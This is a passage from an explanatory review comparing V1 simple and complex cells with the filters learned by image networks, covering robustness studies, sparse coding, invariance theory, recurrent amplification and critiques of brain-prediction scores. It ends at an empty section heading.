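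Slapik and Shouval also measured how many independent directions the responses vary along, using the participation ratio

$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$. If all the variance lies along one direction, $D$ is 1, and if it is spread equally over 100 directions, $D$ is 100. The complex cells had a lower $D$ than the simple cells for both datasets. They had discarded some of the variation between images while making the categories easier to separate.

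Accuracy stayed roughly level up to the simple cells and then jumped at the complex cells. This is expected if the earlier stages are close to linear, because a linear classifier gains little from another weighted sum. The complex cells are the first stage to use squaring, so the jump shows that a nonlinear step helps, but not that the energy model is better than other nonlinear steps. This also fits with the fact that VOneNet works without complex cells, since it has many later nonlinear layers and Slapik and Shouval's classifier has none.

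### Noise, smoothing or resemblance to V1?

VOneNet's robustness may have little to do with its resemblance to V1. An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the conference that published the VOneNet paper, suspected that noise protected against attacks and that large filters helped with corrupted images by averaging over them. Neither property is unique to V1. Dapello and colleagues acknowledged that VOneNet predicts V1 recordings about equally well with and without noise but that its robustness to attacks differs greatly, so a high V1 prediction score is not enough to make a network robust.

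Su and Kempe (2023) tested a different noisy front end in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*. They used CIFAR-10, a small network, and attacks that could change each pixel by up to eight levels. With the VOneBlock, accuracy was 58.7 per cent on unaltered images and 9.5 per cent under attack, slightly below chance. They then replaced the VOneBlock with a standard wavelet scattering transform and added noise of the same strength to every output. One version scored 56.3 per cent on unaltered images and 20.7 per cent under attack. Without noise, the scattering network's accuracy under attack fell to almost zero.

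The two front ends have a lot in common, although Su and Kempe present the result as a success for physics over neuroscience. A scattering transform applies oriented, Gabor-like wavelets, takes the magnitude of each complex-valued output, and averages over nearby positions. The magnitude is the square root of the energy model's output. The result is good evidence that robustness doesn't require neuron-like noise or parameters measured in monkeys, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require oriented filters or phase invariance.

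Measured parameters do seem to matter for corrupted images in at least one setting. Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023), in *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, removed the noise from VOneNet and trained it on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection of photographs. With Gabor parameters drawn from V1 data, the network was about 8 per cent more accurate on corrupted images, in relative terms, than an ordinary ResNet-18. Drawing the parameters evenly from the same range instead lowered its accuracy by about 9 per cent, which eliminated the gain. Dapello and colleagues had found a much smaller effect on full ImageNet.

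Smoothing could explain this difference. Random pixel noise consists largely of fine detail, so a network that relies less on fine detail should cope with it better. Barbulescu and colleagues reject this explanation because both versions had similar numbers of high-frequency filters and the V1 version was marginally better on unaltered images. But they estimated how strongly each group of filters influenced the next layer, and in the V1 version the influence shifted towards larger filters with somewhat coarser stripes. The network could therefore rely less on fine detail even with a similar number of filters that detect it.

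Other results also suggest that smoothing contributes to the gains on corrupted images. Removing VOneNet's high-frequency filters improved its accuracy on noisy and blurred images. *Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) reports that biologically inspired networks rely mainly on low and middle spatial frequencies, while standard networks gain more from high ones. But smoothing does not explain the robustness to attacks, because VOneNet became less robust to them without its high-frequency filters.

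Piper and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against a special role for V1-like filters. They placed a model of the retina and thalamus in front of the VOneBlock. This model has round centre-surround filters, adjusts for brightness and contrast, and adds its own noise. The combined network was slightly more robust than VOneNet, and its first block matched the published tuning of V1 cells better. The team then removed parts of the network and retrained it.

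| Network | Attacks | Corruptions | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both front ends | 53.8 | 41.9 | 70.5 |
| Without the VOneBlock | 51.8 | 42.7 | 71.6 |
| Without the retina and thalamus noise | 48.5 | 41.9 | 72.6 |

Removing every built-in Gabor filter and complex cell lowered accuracy under attack by only two points, and improved accuracy on corrupted and unaltered images. Removing the early noise lowered accuracy under attack by more than five points, even though Piper and colleagues increased the noise in the VOneBlock to compensate. These results show that oriented filters don't have to be built into a robust network, but not that the network can do without them, because its later layers may have learned their own.

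## Why different systems learn the same filters

Image classifiers learn Gabor-like filters without anyone building them in, and so do several models of V1 that aren't trained to classify images. There are three main explanations. Part of the design of convolutional networks is based on theories of the visual cortex. The statistics of natural images favour small, oriented filters. A system that has to ignore shifts of an image may also end up with wave-like filters whatever the images contain.

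These explanations make different predictions. If the architecture is responsible, changing it should change the filters. If image statistics are responsible, changing the training images should change them. If the need to ignore shifts is responsible, a system that learns to ignore rotations instead of shifts should have different filters.

### What the architecture fixes

Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 Neocognitron alternated layers of S-cells (for "simple"), which detect a pattern at one position, with layers of C-cells (for "complex"), which respond when any of several neighbouring S-cells does. AlexNet and VGG-19 kept this alternation of filtering and pooling.

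HMAX, a model of object recognition by Maximilian Riesenhuber and Tomaso Poggio, was based more directly on the cortex. *Realistic Modeling of Simple and Complex Cell Tuning in the HMAX Model* (Serre and Riesenhuber, 2004) describes a first layer of bar-shaped filters at four orientations and twelve sizes, centred on every pixel. Each unit in the second layer takes the largest response among filters of one orientation, over neighbouring positions, similar sizes and both polarities. Two more layers repeat the pattern with combinations of bars. In the original model, only the final stage, which stores views of particular objects, involves learning. Serre and Riesenhuber later replaced the bar filters with Gabor filters and set their sizes, wavelengths and pooling ranges by hand to match recordings from monkeys. HMAX's complex cells therefore provide no evidence about what learning produces.

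A convolutional network is an intermediate case because its designers build in the pooling, but it learns its oriented filters. The pooling follows Hubel and Wiesel's idea of how complex cells work, so if a unit above a pooling step tolerates shifts, its resemblance to a complex cell is partly designed. The learned filters are more independent evidence.

Boutin, Franciosini and colleagues (2022), in *Pooling strategies in V1 can account for the functional and structural diversity*, separated the two properties by changing only the pooling in a two-layer model of V1. Each layer learns to reconstruct its input from a few active units, with max pooling between the layers. Under every pooling rule, the first layer learned edge filters and all its units were simple by the F1/F0 test. In the second layer, pooling over two-by-two blocks of positions produced about as many complex cells as simple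 ones, while pooling only across different filters at the same position produced no complex cells. Pooling over both made the second layer strongly phase-invariant.

The design therefore seems to explain much of the phase tolerance but little of the edge detection. Pooling over position alone also reproduced what is found in mice and rats, which have complex cells but no orderly map of preferred orientation across V1.

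### Localised filters without convolution

The designer of a convolutional network makes its filters small. In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) removed this constraint by giving each of 100 hidden units a weight for every pixel of a 28-by-28 image. They made the images from smooth random patterns, using a saturating function to turn gentle slopes into sharp edges. The network had to distinguish fine patterns from coarse ones, and was right more than 98 per cent of the time.

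To measure how concentrated a unit's weights were, they used the inverse participation ratio:

$$\text{IPR}(w)=\frac{\sum_i w_i^4}{\left(\sum_i w_i^2\right)^2}$$

The ratio is 1 if a single weight is non-zero and 1/784 if all 784 weights are equal. It rose during training for about half the units, whose weights became concentrated in a small region of the image. The other half detected the fine patterns, and their weights became mixtures of a few waves that filled the whole image.

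Ingrosso and Goldt then kept the architecture and task the same but trained the network on Gaussian images, which had the same correlations between pixels but no sharp edges. Every unit became a mixture of image-wide waves, so the sharp edges in the original images must have produced the small, localised filters. A convolutional network trained on a one-dimensional version of the original task also learned filters that closely resembled the localised ones.

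The ratio doesn't measure orientation, and the images were artificial. The experiment helps explain why learned filters are small, but the evidence that they should also be oriented comes from models trained on photographs.

### Sparse coding and independent components

The best-known of these models is sparse coding, which Bruno Olshausen and David Field introduced in 1996. Brito and Gerstner (2016), in *Nonlinear Hebbian learning as a unifying principle in receptive field formation*, give its objective as

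$$E=\tfrac12\lVert x-Wy\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k S(y_k)$$

Here $x$ is an image patch, each column of $W$ is a feature, and $y_k$ is the activity of the unit that represents feature $k$. The first term is the error when the model rebuilds the patch from its features. The second term penalises activity, for example with $S(y)=|y|$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For each patch, the model finds the activities that minimise $E$, then adjusts the features slightly to lower $E$ further.

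Suppose a patch contains one edge. If a feature matches that edge, a single unit with an activity of 1 can represent it. If the features are waves that fill the patch, the model needs several of them. Four units with activities of ½ have the same total squared activity, but the penalty doubles from 1 to 2. With sixteen units at ¼, it rises to 4. The model therefore does best with features that match recurring structures in the images, and in photographs many of these are short stretches of edge.

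The same preference shows up in the outputs of single filters. A small oriented filter gives almost no output on most image patches but a large output when it lands on an edge, so its outputs have a long-tailed distribution (high kurtosis). The output distributions of filters with random weights have shorter tails.

Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible. In *Information maximization principle explains the emergence of complex cell-like neurons*, Tanaka and Nakamura (2013) connect this to efficient coding by explaining that units with dependent outputs partly repeat one another. Two normally distributed outputs with a variance of 1 have a joint entropy of 4.09 bits if they are independent, but only 3.59 bits if their correlation is 0.71. ICA also learns filters like those of simple cells when it is trained on photographs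 and assumes long-tailed outputs.

Brito and Gerstner showed that for a single neuron, sparse coding and ICA use essentially the same learning rule, apart from a step that controls the overall size of the weights:

$$\Delta w\propto x\,f(w\cdot x)$$

Each weight changes according to its input and a nonlinear function $f$ of the neuron's total input. The two methods, and several models of how synapses change, differ only in $f$. Brito and Gerstner tried ten functions on photographs, and seven produced localised, oriented filters. Reversing the sign of any of the seven produced random-looking filters. The other three functions, which were linear or symmetric, produced no oriented filters.

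A single neuron could learn these filters, so they don't depend on many units competing to represent each image. But most of these simulations used whitened images, in which the pairwise correlations between pixels have been removed. With partly whitened images, a network of four neurons learned filters that spread over most of the patch, and more localised filters appeared only in networks of 50 and 1,000 neurons. Preprocessing and network size affected the shapes of the filters more than the choice of $f$ did.

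Image statistics explain some properties of the filters better than others. In *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, Loxley (2013) adapted the parameters of Gabor functions directly to images. Learning mostly affected their size, aspect ratio and stripe spacing, and adapting orientation or phase seemed to bring no benefit. The model therefore doesn't explain why the phases of macaque simple cells cluster around 0 and 90 degrees, as Ringach found. Orientation may matter more than the model implies, since the five functions that Brito and Gerstner examined most closely all favoured horizontal and vertical filters.

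### Why a classifier needs no sparsity penalty

AlexNet's training objective doesn't mention sparseness or independence. Lufkin, Saxe and Grant (2025), in *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields*, show how localised weights can arise anyway. They studied a single rectified unit learning to tell coarse patterns from fine ones, much as in Ingrosso and Goldt's task. Early in training, and for large images, its weights approximately follow

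$$\frac{2}{\tau}\frac{dw}{dt}=\varphi\!\left(\frac{\Sigma_1 w}{\sqrt{w\cdot\Sigma_1 w}}\right)-(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1)\,w$$

where $\Sigma_0$ and $\Sigma_1$ hold the correlations between pixels in the two classes and $\tau$ sets the speed of learning. The last term mainly limits the size of the weights. Their shape depends on $\varphi$, which acts on each position separately and is determined by the distribution of single pixel values.

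If the pixels are Gaussian with a variance of 1, $\varphi(a)=\sqrt{2/\pi}\,a$. This amplifies large and small values in the same proportion, so the weights don't localise. If each pixel is either $-1$ or $+1$, $\varphi(a)$ is almost the same for small $a$ but grows faster for large $a$. At $a=0.8$ it is 0.82, compared with 0.64 for Gaussian pixels. Positions with a larger $a$ therefore gain proportionally more, and the weights gather in one place.

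This account differs measurably from sparse coding. Sparse coding favours features with high kurtosis, but in Ingrosso and Goldt's network the kurtosis of the units' total inputs fell as the weights became localised. Pixels of $\pm1$ promote localisation most strongly, although they have the lowest possible kurtosis, and some distributions with very high kurtosis don't produce it at all. Two systems can therefore have similar small filters but different response statistics.

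### Learning to ignore phase

To model complex cells, Hyvärinen and Hoyer's independent subspace analysis extends ICA from single filters to small groups. The output of group $G$ is its energy:

$$e_G=\sum_{i\in G}(w_i\cdot x)^2$$

Learning makes the energies of different groups as independent as possible but allows filters within a group to depend on one another. An edge at one orientation can appear at any phase, so filters that share an orientation but differ in phase tend to be active in the same places. Putting them in one group therefore makes the groups more independent. Lian and colleagues object that much of this result is built into the model, because its groups are fixed and squaring makes every response insensitive to polarity before learning starts.

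Slow feature analysis starts from a different objective. It minimises the average squared rate of change of each output $y$:

$$\Delta(y)=\langle\dot y^2\rangle$$

A search for slowly changing outputs requires each output to have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, which rules out constant outputs, and requires different outputs to be uncorrelated. The search favours the energy of a quadrature pair over a simple cell's response, because the energy stays the same as a grating drifts past while the simple cell's response rises and falls.

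Dähne and colleagues trained their units on simulated retinal waves, the bursts of activity that spread across the retina before the eyes of many mammals open. Most of the units had an F1/F0 ratio below 1, like complex cells, which suggests that complex cells could begin to form without any visual experience. Quadrature pairs appeared in only about half of all the units, and many must therefore reach a low ratio in some other way. The method searches among all quadratic functions of the pixels, so squaring was available from the start.

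A model can learn which filters belong together from motion. *Learning V1 Simple Cells with Vector Representation of Local Content* (2019) describes a model trained on pairs of images that differ by small local movements. On average, Gabor functions accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in its filters, and most of the paired filters differed in phase by about 90 degrees.

But motion isn't necessary. Chuang (2025), *A factorization model of V1 complex cells is selectively invariant*, describes a model that learns from natural images without motion cues. Each unit has two filters, and the model represents their joint response as an amplitude and a phase. In a perfect quadrature pair, the outputs would be $a\cos\phi$ and $a\sin\phi$, so $a$ would give the strength of the pattern and $\phi$ its position. The model learned approximate quadrature pairs, along with pairs that represent changes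 other than a shift. Its units were also more selective than those in the standard energy model. The design specifies that filters come in pairs, as subspace analysis specifies groups, but the model learns how the two filters in a pair are related.

Tanaka and Nakamura asked whether a model could learn to ignore polarity if its inputs were rectified, as the outputs of real simple cells are. They first learned edge filters by ICA, then trained a second layer to maximise the entropy of the network's outputs. After training, the second-layer units gave equal weight to two filters with opposite signs. As in InceptionV1's complex Gabor circuit, this removes sensitivity to polarity but not necessarily to phase.

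### A biologically plausible pooling rule

Lian and colleagues' model learns both the edge filters and the pooling, using rules that a synapse could plausibly follow. It first learns 100 simple cells from photographs by a form of sparse coding. It then learns their connections to 100 complex cells from a two-minute natural video:

$$\Delta a_{ij}=\eta\left[x_i\,r_j\,(r_j-\theta_j)-\gamma a_{ij}\right]$$

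Here $a_{ij}$ is the connection from simple cell $i$ to complex cell $j$, $x_i$ is the simple cell's response averaged over 15 frames, and $r_j$ is the complex cell's response. The threshold $\theta_j$ slowly follows the average of $r_j^2$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\gamma$ makes unused connections fade. A connection strengthens when its input is active and the complex cell's response is above the threshold. Over 15 frames, a moving edge excites simple cells that share an orientation but differ in phase, so their connections strengthen together. Still photographs with random jitter gave similar results.

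With this rule alone, the complex cells were nearly identical. They all drew on the same few simple cells, and 90 of the 100 simple cells had no substantial connection to any complex cell. Dividing each complex cell's response by a measure of the others' activity made them compete enough to differ. The model then produced a range of F1/F0 ratios, which closely matched those of recorded complex cells at one setting of the competition. The model's distribution of orientation tolerance overlapped with data from cats by 89 per cent, but its distribution of phase tolerance overlapped by only 60 per cent.

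Lian and colleagues also tried sparse coding for the second stage, and it failed to reproduce the behavior of complex cells. The model learned to pool simple cells with many phases, but the complex cells competed so strongly that each responded to only a few phases. Sparse coding can therefore explain simple cells without explaining complex cells, at least in this kind of hierarchy.

| Model | Training input | Built in | Learned |
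|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace analysis | Still photographs | Squaring, fixed groups | Filters |
| Slow feature analysis | Simulated retinal waves | Quadratic functions | Filters and their weights |
| Tanaka and Nakamura | Still photographs | Rectified filters of both signs | Filters and pooling weights |
| Lian and colleagues | Photographs, then video | Rectification, competition | Filters and pooling weights |
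| Chuang | Natural images | Two filters per unit | Filters |

All five models have some of the structure of a complex cell built in, so none of them shows that image statistics alone can produce one.

### A theorem about invariance

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) shows that wave-like filters follow from invariance alone, with no assumption about the images. The result applies to a finite group, which is a finite set of transformations in which any two combine to give another member and each has an inverse. The shifts of a row of pixels form such a group if the row is treated as a ring, so that a pattern that moves off one end comes back at the other.

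The theorem says that if a network of a certain kind is invariant to a finite group, each neuron's weights are a harmonic of that group, up to a linear transformation. For shifts, the harmonics are the waves of the ordinary Fourier transform. If the weights of different neurons are also orthogonal, equal in length and numerous enough to form a complete set, together they make up the whole transform. The main assumptions are:

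- The weights are complex numbers, and no neuron's weights are all zero.
- Transforming the input has the same effect as applying the inverse transformation to the weights.
- The function that the network computes almost determines its weights. For shifts, if two sets of weights have the same lengths and compute the same function, each neuron's weights may differ only by a complex factor of length 1. Marchetti and colleagues call this property "unitary symmetries".

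Take a ring of $d$ pixels with values $x_0,\dots,x_{d-1}$. Its Fourier coefficient at frequency $k$ is

$$X_k=\sum_{g=0}^{d-1}x_g\,e^{-2\pi i gk/d}$$

Shifting the pattern by $s$ pixels multiplies this by $e^{-2\pi i sk/d}$, a number of length 1. The coefficient's phase changes, but its squared magnitude $|X_k|^2$ does not. Written with real numbers,

$$|X_k|^2=\Bigl(\sum_g x_g\cos\tfrac{2\pi gk}{d}\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\sum_g x_g\sin\tfrac{2\pi gk}{d}\Bigr)^2$$

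which is the energy model with waves that go all the way round the ring. With four pixels and $k=1$, the cosine filter is $(1,0,-1,0)$ and the sine filter is $(0,1,0,-1)$. The pattern $(3,1,0,0)$ gives outputs of 3 and 1. Shifted by one pixel, it becomes $(0,3,1,0)$ and gives $-1$ and 3. The squares add up to 10 both times.

This shows that Fourier waves give invariance. The theorem proves the converse, that invariance requires Fourier waves. For a single neuron, suppose that $|w\cdot x|^2$ stays the same when any input $x$, real or complex, shifts by one pixel. Then shifting the weights instead must also leave the function unchanged, so the shifted weights can differ from the originals only by a factor $e^{i\alpha}$. Each weight is therefore $e^{i\alpha}$ or $e^{-i\alpha}$ times the one before it, depending on the direction of the shift. Taking $d$ steps round the ring leads back to the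 first weight, so $\alpha$ must be a multiple of $2\pi/d$. The only weights that satisfy this are Fourier waves.

The assumption of complex weights is important because a complex weight vector is a pair of real filters, which gives each neuron the two filters that an energy model needs. A single real filter followed by a ReLU could be invariant to every shift only if all its weights were equal, and it would then detect only average brightness.

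Marchetti and colleagues also trained small networks on groups with six or eight members, and could work out from the weights how the members of each group combine. But the training objective explicitly rewarded invariance and orthogonal weights. Ordinary image classifiers have real-valued weights, their filters need not be orthogonal, and they are only approximately invariant to shifts. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to AlexNet or InceptionV1, although it suggests why invariance and wave-like filters go together. Its clearest prediction is that networks trained to be invariant to different transformations should learn different filters. A network trained to be invariant to rotations did learn weights that resemble circular harmonics, the waves that run around a circle.

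### From waves to Gabor functions

A Fourier wave fills the image, while a Gabor function fades out after a few stripes. Shifting a Gabor function moves its window as well as its stripes, so the result is not the original multiplied by a constant, and the theorem therefore excludes Gabor functions. Marchetti and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest that a mathematics of partial symmetries might close it.

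The window also limits a Gabor pair's invariance. A quadrature pair responds equally to every phase of a large grating, but its response to a small dot is proportional to the square of the window's value at the dot. The window of the round Gabor filter described earlier falls to 44 per cent of its peak half a wavelength from the centre, so a dot at that distance produces only 19 per cent of the maximum response. A pair of Fourier waves would respond equally to a dot at any position.

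Anselmi, Leibo and colleagues (2014), in *Unsupervised learning of invariant representations with low sample complexity*, a theory from Tomaso Poggio's group, gives a reason for the window. In the theory, a set of simple cells stores a template $t$ and its transformed copies $gt$. A complex cell compares the image $I$ with each copy and averages the results after applying a function $\eta$:

$$\mu(I)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\eta\bigl(\langle I,gt\rangle\bigr)$$

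Transforming the image only changes which copy gives which result, so the average stays the same. If $\eta$ squares its input, this average is a form of the energy model, and very high powers approximate max pooling. The stored copies also work for objects the system has never seen, so Anselmi and colleagues think such a system could learn to recognise an object from very few examples.

A real complex cell can pool over only a limited range of positions, say from $-b$ to $b$. When the image shifts, some responses leave this range and others enter it. The average stays the same if the responses near the ends of the range are zero. If the template responds only within a distance $a$ of the image feature, a feature at the centre can move by up to $b-a$ without changing the average. A small template therefore gives exact invariance over a limited range. The other solution is a template or image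 that repeats, so that the responses leaving at one end are matched by those entering at the other, as with a Fourier wave on a ring.

The same argument applies to changes of scale, except that the template must be limited to a narrow band of spatial frequencies. Gabor functions are the best compromise between the two limits, and Anselmi and colleagues conclude that optimal invariance to shifts and scaling implies Gabor templates. The scale argument is less convincing as an explanation of V1, because complex cells there remain selective for stripe spacing. The shift argument is more general, since every cell in V1 responds to only part of the image.

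Small filters have at least three possible causes: the designer's choice of filter size, sharp edges in the images, and pooling over a limited range. Slow feature analysis also supports the idea that limiting each unit's input area matters. According to Dähne and colleagues, its theory predicts that shifting images would produce infinitely large quadrature pairs if the receptive fields had no boundary. In their simulation, each unit received input from only 16 by 16 pixels.

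### What oriented filters can't reveal

Sparse coding, ICA, slow feature analysis and object classification can all produce oriented filters, so finding these filters in V1 does little to show which objective, if any, the brain follows. Brito and Gerstner draw this conclusion for models of cortical learning, and it also applies to image classifiers. AlexNet's Gabor-like filters are not evidence that V1 develops by learning to recognise objects. Chowers and Weiss's networks developed much the same first-layer frequency profile even when trained on random labels.

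A detailed match between filter shapes is only slightly more informative. The receptive fields Ringach measured in macaques had fewer stripes than sparse coding and ICA predicted. This mismatch might come from the details of the simulations rather than from the learning rules, because Brito and Gerstner found that network size and preprocessing can change the shapes more than the learning rule does.

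The models differ more in what they need to learn complex cells. Slow feature analysis depends on the order of the images, whereas subspace analysis and Chuang's model do not. If slowness is the brain's objective, an animal raised with scrambled sequences of images should develop fewer phase-invariant cells or less invariant ones, though its simple cells could still be normal. Retinal waves before birth or eye-opening would weaken this test, because they could provide some of the missing continuity. Anselmi and colleagues proposed a related test of their theory, using mice raised in virtual environments.

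## What resemblance shows about shared computation

Several learning objectives produce oriented filters, so finding these filters in both image networks and V1 does not show that the two share a goal. The filters could still be a sign that both process edges in the same way. That would require different networks to learn the same features and connect them alike, and the cortex to contain those features and its neurons to compute them by the same steps. There is much stronger evidence that networks and the cortex share features than that they compute them by the same steps.

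### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) claimed in *Zoom In* that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They define a feature as a direction in a layer's responses, often a single unit, and a circuit as a set of features together with the weights that connect them. They called the claim universality and labelled it speculative. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of a vision model learns Gabor filters, and Olah and colleagues argued that if later layers also contain meaningful features, it would be natural for those to recur too.

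"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50, but describes this evidence as anecdotal. It also identifies a weakness in earlier studies that matched units across networks by correlating their responses. A unit that detects fur and a unit that detects dogs' bodies respond to many of the same photographs, so a high correlation doesn't show that they detect the same thing. To establish universality, researchers would need to characterise several features in many models, then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each one.

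Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held for artificial networks, it would be tempting to speculate that biological networks learn similar features. They were encouraged by reports of curve-selective neurons and by artificial networks' success at predicting neural responses. A match with cortex could be a stronger test than a match between two artificial networks, because the four networks above all use convolution and rectification and mostly learned from the same photographs. But the cortical evidence that Olah and colleagues cited describes how neurons respond, not the circuits that produce those responses.

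Phase-invariant units also fit the hypothesis poorly. Cadena and colleagues found many in VGG-19 but very few in comparable layers of ResNet-50, so even convolutional networks trained on the same task do not reliably develop them.

### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. The levels also apply to a complex cell.

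| Level | Cash register | Complex cell, on the energy model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Add up prices | Signal an edge's orientation whatever its phase |
| Algorithm | Add digits from the right and carry the tens | Apply two filters, square the outputs and add them |
| Physical implementation | Gears or silicon | Neurons and synapses |

He and colleagues argue that each study should state whether its claim concerns the purpose of a computation, its algorithm or its physical implementation. Tuning curves and F1/F0 ratios describe what a unit does with its input. They give little indication of why the system needs that response, and they don't identify the algorithm, just as a correct total doesn't show whether a cash register works in decimal or binary. Nobody suggests that networks and brains share a physical implementation, but whether they use the same algorithm is disputed.

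### A third route to phase invariance

The energy model and Hubel and Wiesel's pooling scheme are both feedforward. In *Complex cells as cortically amplified simple cells*, Chance, Nelson and Abbott (1999) proposed instead that V1 cells make one another phase-invariant through mutual excitation. This is anatomically plausible because most of the synapses on a V1 neuron come from other cortical cells.

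A conference paper by the same group, *Recurrent Cortical Amplification Produces Complex Cell Responses*, gives the equations. Each of $N$ neurons receives the output $I_i$ of one rectified Gabor filter, so on its own it would be a simple cell. The filters' phases are spread evenly around the cycle, and every neuron excites every other equally. The firing rate $r_i$ follows

$$\tau\frac{dr_i}{dt}=I_i+\frac{g}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j-r_i$$

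where $\tau$ is a time constant and $g$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the recurrent connections. When $N$ is large, the rates settle at

$$r_i=I_i+(G-1)\,\bar I,\qquad G=\frac{1}{1-g}$$

Here $\bar I$ is the average filter output across the network, and $G$ is the gain. As a grating drifts past, $\bar I$ stays almost constant, because some of the filters always match its phase. Each neuron's response is therefore a simple-cell response plus a constant, and the constant grows with the gain. The ratio works out at

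$$\frac{F_1}{F_0}=\frac{\pi}{2G}$$

This gives 1.57 at a gain of 1, 0.31 at a gain of 5 and 0.08 at a gain of 20. On this account, simple and complex cells belong to the same circuit and differ only in gain, rather than forming two stages of processing.

The settled response is also a weighted sum of rectified filters. A feedforward layer with suitable weights would give exactly the same response to any still image, so matched tuning could not distinguish the two mechanisms. Blocking connections could help tell them apart. Chance and colleagues predicted that blocking local excitation would turn complex cells into simple ones, and that raising the gain would turn simple cells into complex ones. They cite experiments in which blocking inhibition, which should raise the gain, gave simple cells some properties of complex cells.

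Many complex cells become sensitive to the phase of a grating when its contrast is low. *Synaptic Basis for Contrast-Dependent Shifts in Functional Identity in Mouse V1* (Yunzab, Choi and colleagues, 2019) reports that the synaptic input to these cells changes too. In intracellular recordings from anaesthetised mice, the ratio of modulation to mean in the cell's voltage rose along with the spike ratio as contrast fell. If the effect came only from the spike threshold, which a weak input would cross only at some phases, the voltage ratio should have stayed the same.

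That fits recurrent amplification and counts against the cell's own threshold being the whole explanation. It isn't decisive, because thresholds in the simple cells that feed a complex cell would also alter its input, though in an idealised pool they could raise the ratio by no more than about 27 per cent. The sample was also small, and 13 of the 20 cells tested with drifting gratings were simple. The recurrent model also leaves much unexplained. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* argues that it does not account for complex cells' selectivity for binocular disparity, the small difference between the two eyes' views.

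### Differences between the systems

A feedforward image network has no connections between units in the same layer, so it cannot use recurrent amplification. It also differs from V1 in other ways, not all equally relevant to a claim about complex cells.

| Property | V1 | Standard image networks |
|---|---|---|
| Divisive normalisation | Yes | In AlexNet and InceptionV1, not in VGG-19 or ResNet-50 |
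| Surround suppression | From well outside the receptive field | Only from within a fixed region |
| Feedback from later stages | Yes | No |
| Response over time | Yes | No, one pass per image |
| Weights shared across positions | No | Yes |

**Divisive normalisation** means dividing a cell's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. For a single grating of contrast $c$, a simple version is

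$$R=\frac{c^2}{\sigma^2+c^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is a constant. If $\sigma$ is 0.2, raising the contrast from 0.2 to 1 increases $R$ from 0.5 to 0.96, whereas the output of a plain energy model grows 25-fold. But if the pool covers all phases, its total stays steady as the grating drifts, and dividing by it leaves the F1/F0 ratio unchanged. A network without normalisation could therefore share V1's method of ignoring phase and still respond very differently to contrast.

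Surround suppression affects phase invariance. In *'Simplification' of responses of complex cells in cat striate cortex*, Bardy, Huang and colleagues (2006) surrounded a cell's preferred grating with gratings of other orientations that would not have driven the cell on their own. Half the complex cells then had an F1/F0 ratio above 1. In these cells, at least, phase invariance depends on a wider circuit that a feedforward network lacks.

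The same study tested feedback by temporarily inactivating a later visual area. This turned 30 per cent of complex cells into simple-like cells and did not raise the ratios of simple cells. Most complex cells kept ratios below 1, so not all of them need feedback from that area. In a feedforward network, by contrast, deleting every later layer would not change the early units.

Timing is harder to judge. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues note that people identify objects in about 150 milliseconds, which they consider too quick for recurrence. That would favour feedforward models of recognition, but recurrent connections within V1 might be fast enough. In the recurrent model, the shared part of the response builds up with a time constant of $\tau G$, where $G$ is the gain. Chance and colleagues set $\tau$ to 1 millisecond, so a gain of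 20 gives a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Yunzab and colleagues set $\tau$ to 20 milliseconds, and the same gain would then give 400 milliseconds, which is too slow.

Shared weights matter mainly to claims about learning. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compare a repeated filter to a set of simple cells with the same orientation at different positions in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. A convolutional network gets those copies automatically, whereas the cortex has to develop each one through its own synapses and then connect the right ones. Knowing that weights are shared tells us little about what one unit computes after training, and Ingrosso and Goldt showed that small filters can form without sharing.

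### The case against prediction scores

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023) that researchers have inferred shared mechanisms from evidence that cannot support that conclusion. A digital clock can perfectly predict the time shown on a mechanical clock, though the two work by different mechanisms. Prediction scores average over images that vary in many ways at once, so they do not show which property of the images produced the match. A controlled experiment changes one property and checks whether both systems respond.

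Their clearest example is a simulation by Dujmović and colleagues, who trained a network on photographs with small added patches of pixels whose locations revealed the category. In one version, they placed the patches close together for categories that evoke similar responses in macaque inferotemporal cortex. The network's RSA score with the cortex then matched that of networks trained normally on natural images, even though it could classify the pictures by their patches. The score reflected the similar arrangement of categories that the experimenters had built into the patch locations.

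*Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that reweighting networks' features to fit brain data improved the networks' match with human inferotemporal cortex by 124 per cent. Much of the final agreement therefore came from the fitting.

V1 scores are not especially stable either. Bowers and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.42 across networks between Brain-Score's two V1 benchmarks. One network ranked in the top ten on the first benchmark, with a score of 0.783, but outside the top 110 on the second, with 0.245. They also cite a brain-imaging study by Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam that found strong RSA matches only between early layers and V1, and only for familiar objects.

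The critique also covers behaviour. Networks tend to classify pictures by texture, while people go by shape, and Bowers and colleagues conclude that networks explain almost no findings from the psychology of vision. This is weaker evidence about early units, because a network could process edges as V1 does and then use the results differently. Part of the criticism also doesn't apply to the grating experiments on network units, which vary phase and hold the rest of the image constant, as Bowers and colleagues want. However, those experiments don't establish the mechanism.

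### Replies to the critics

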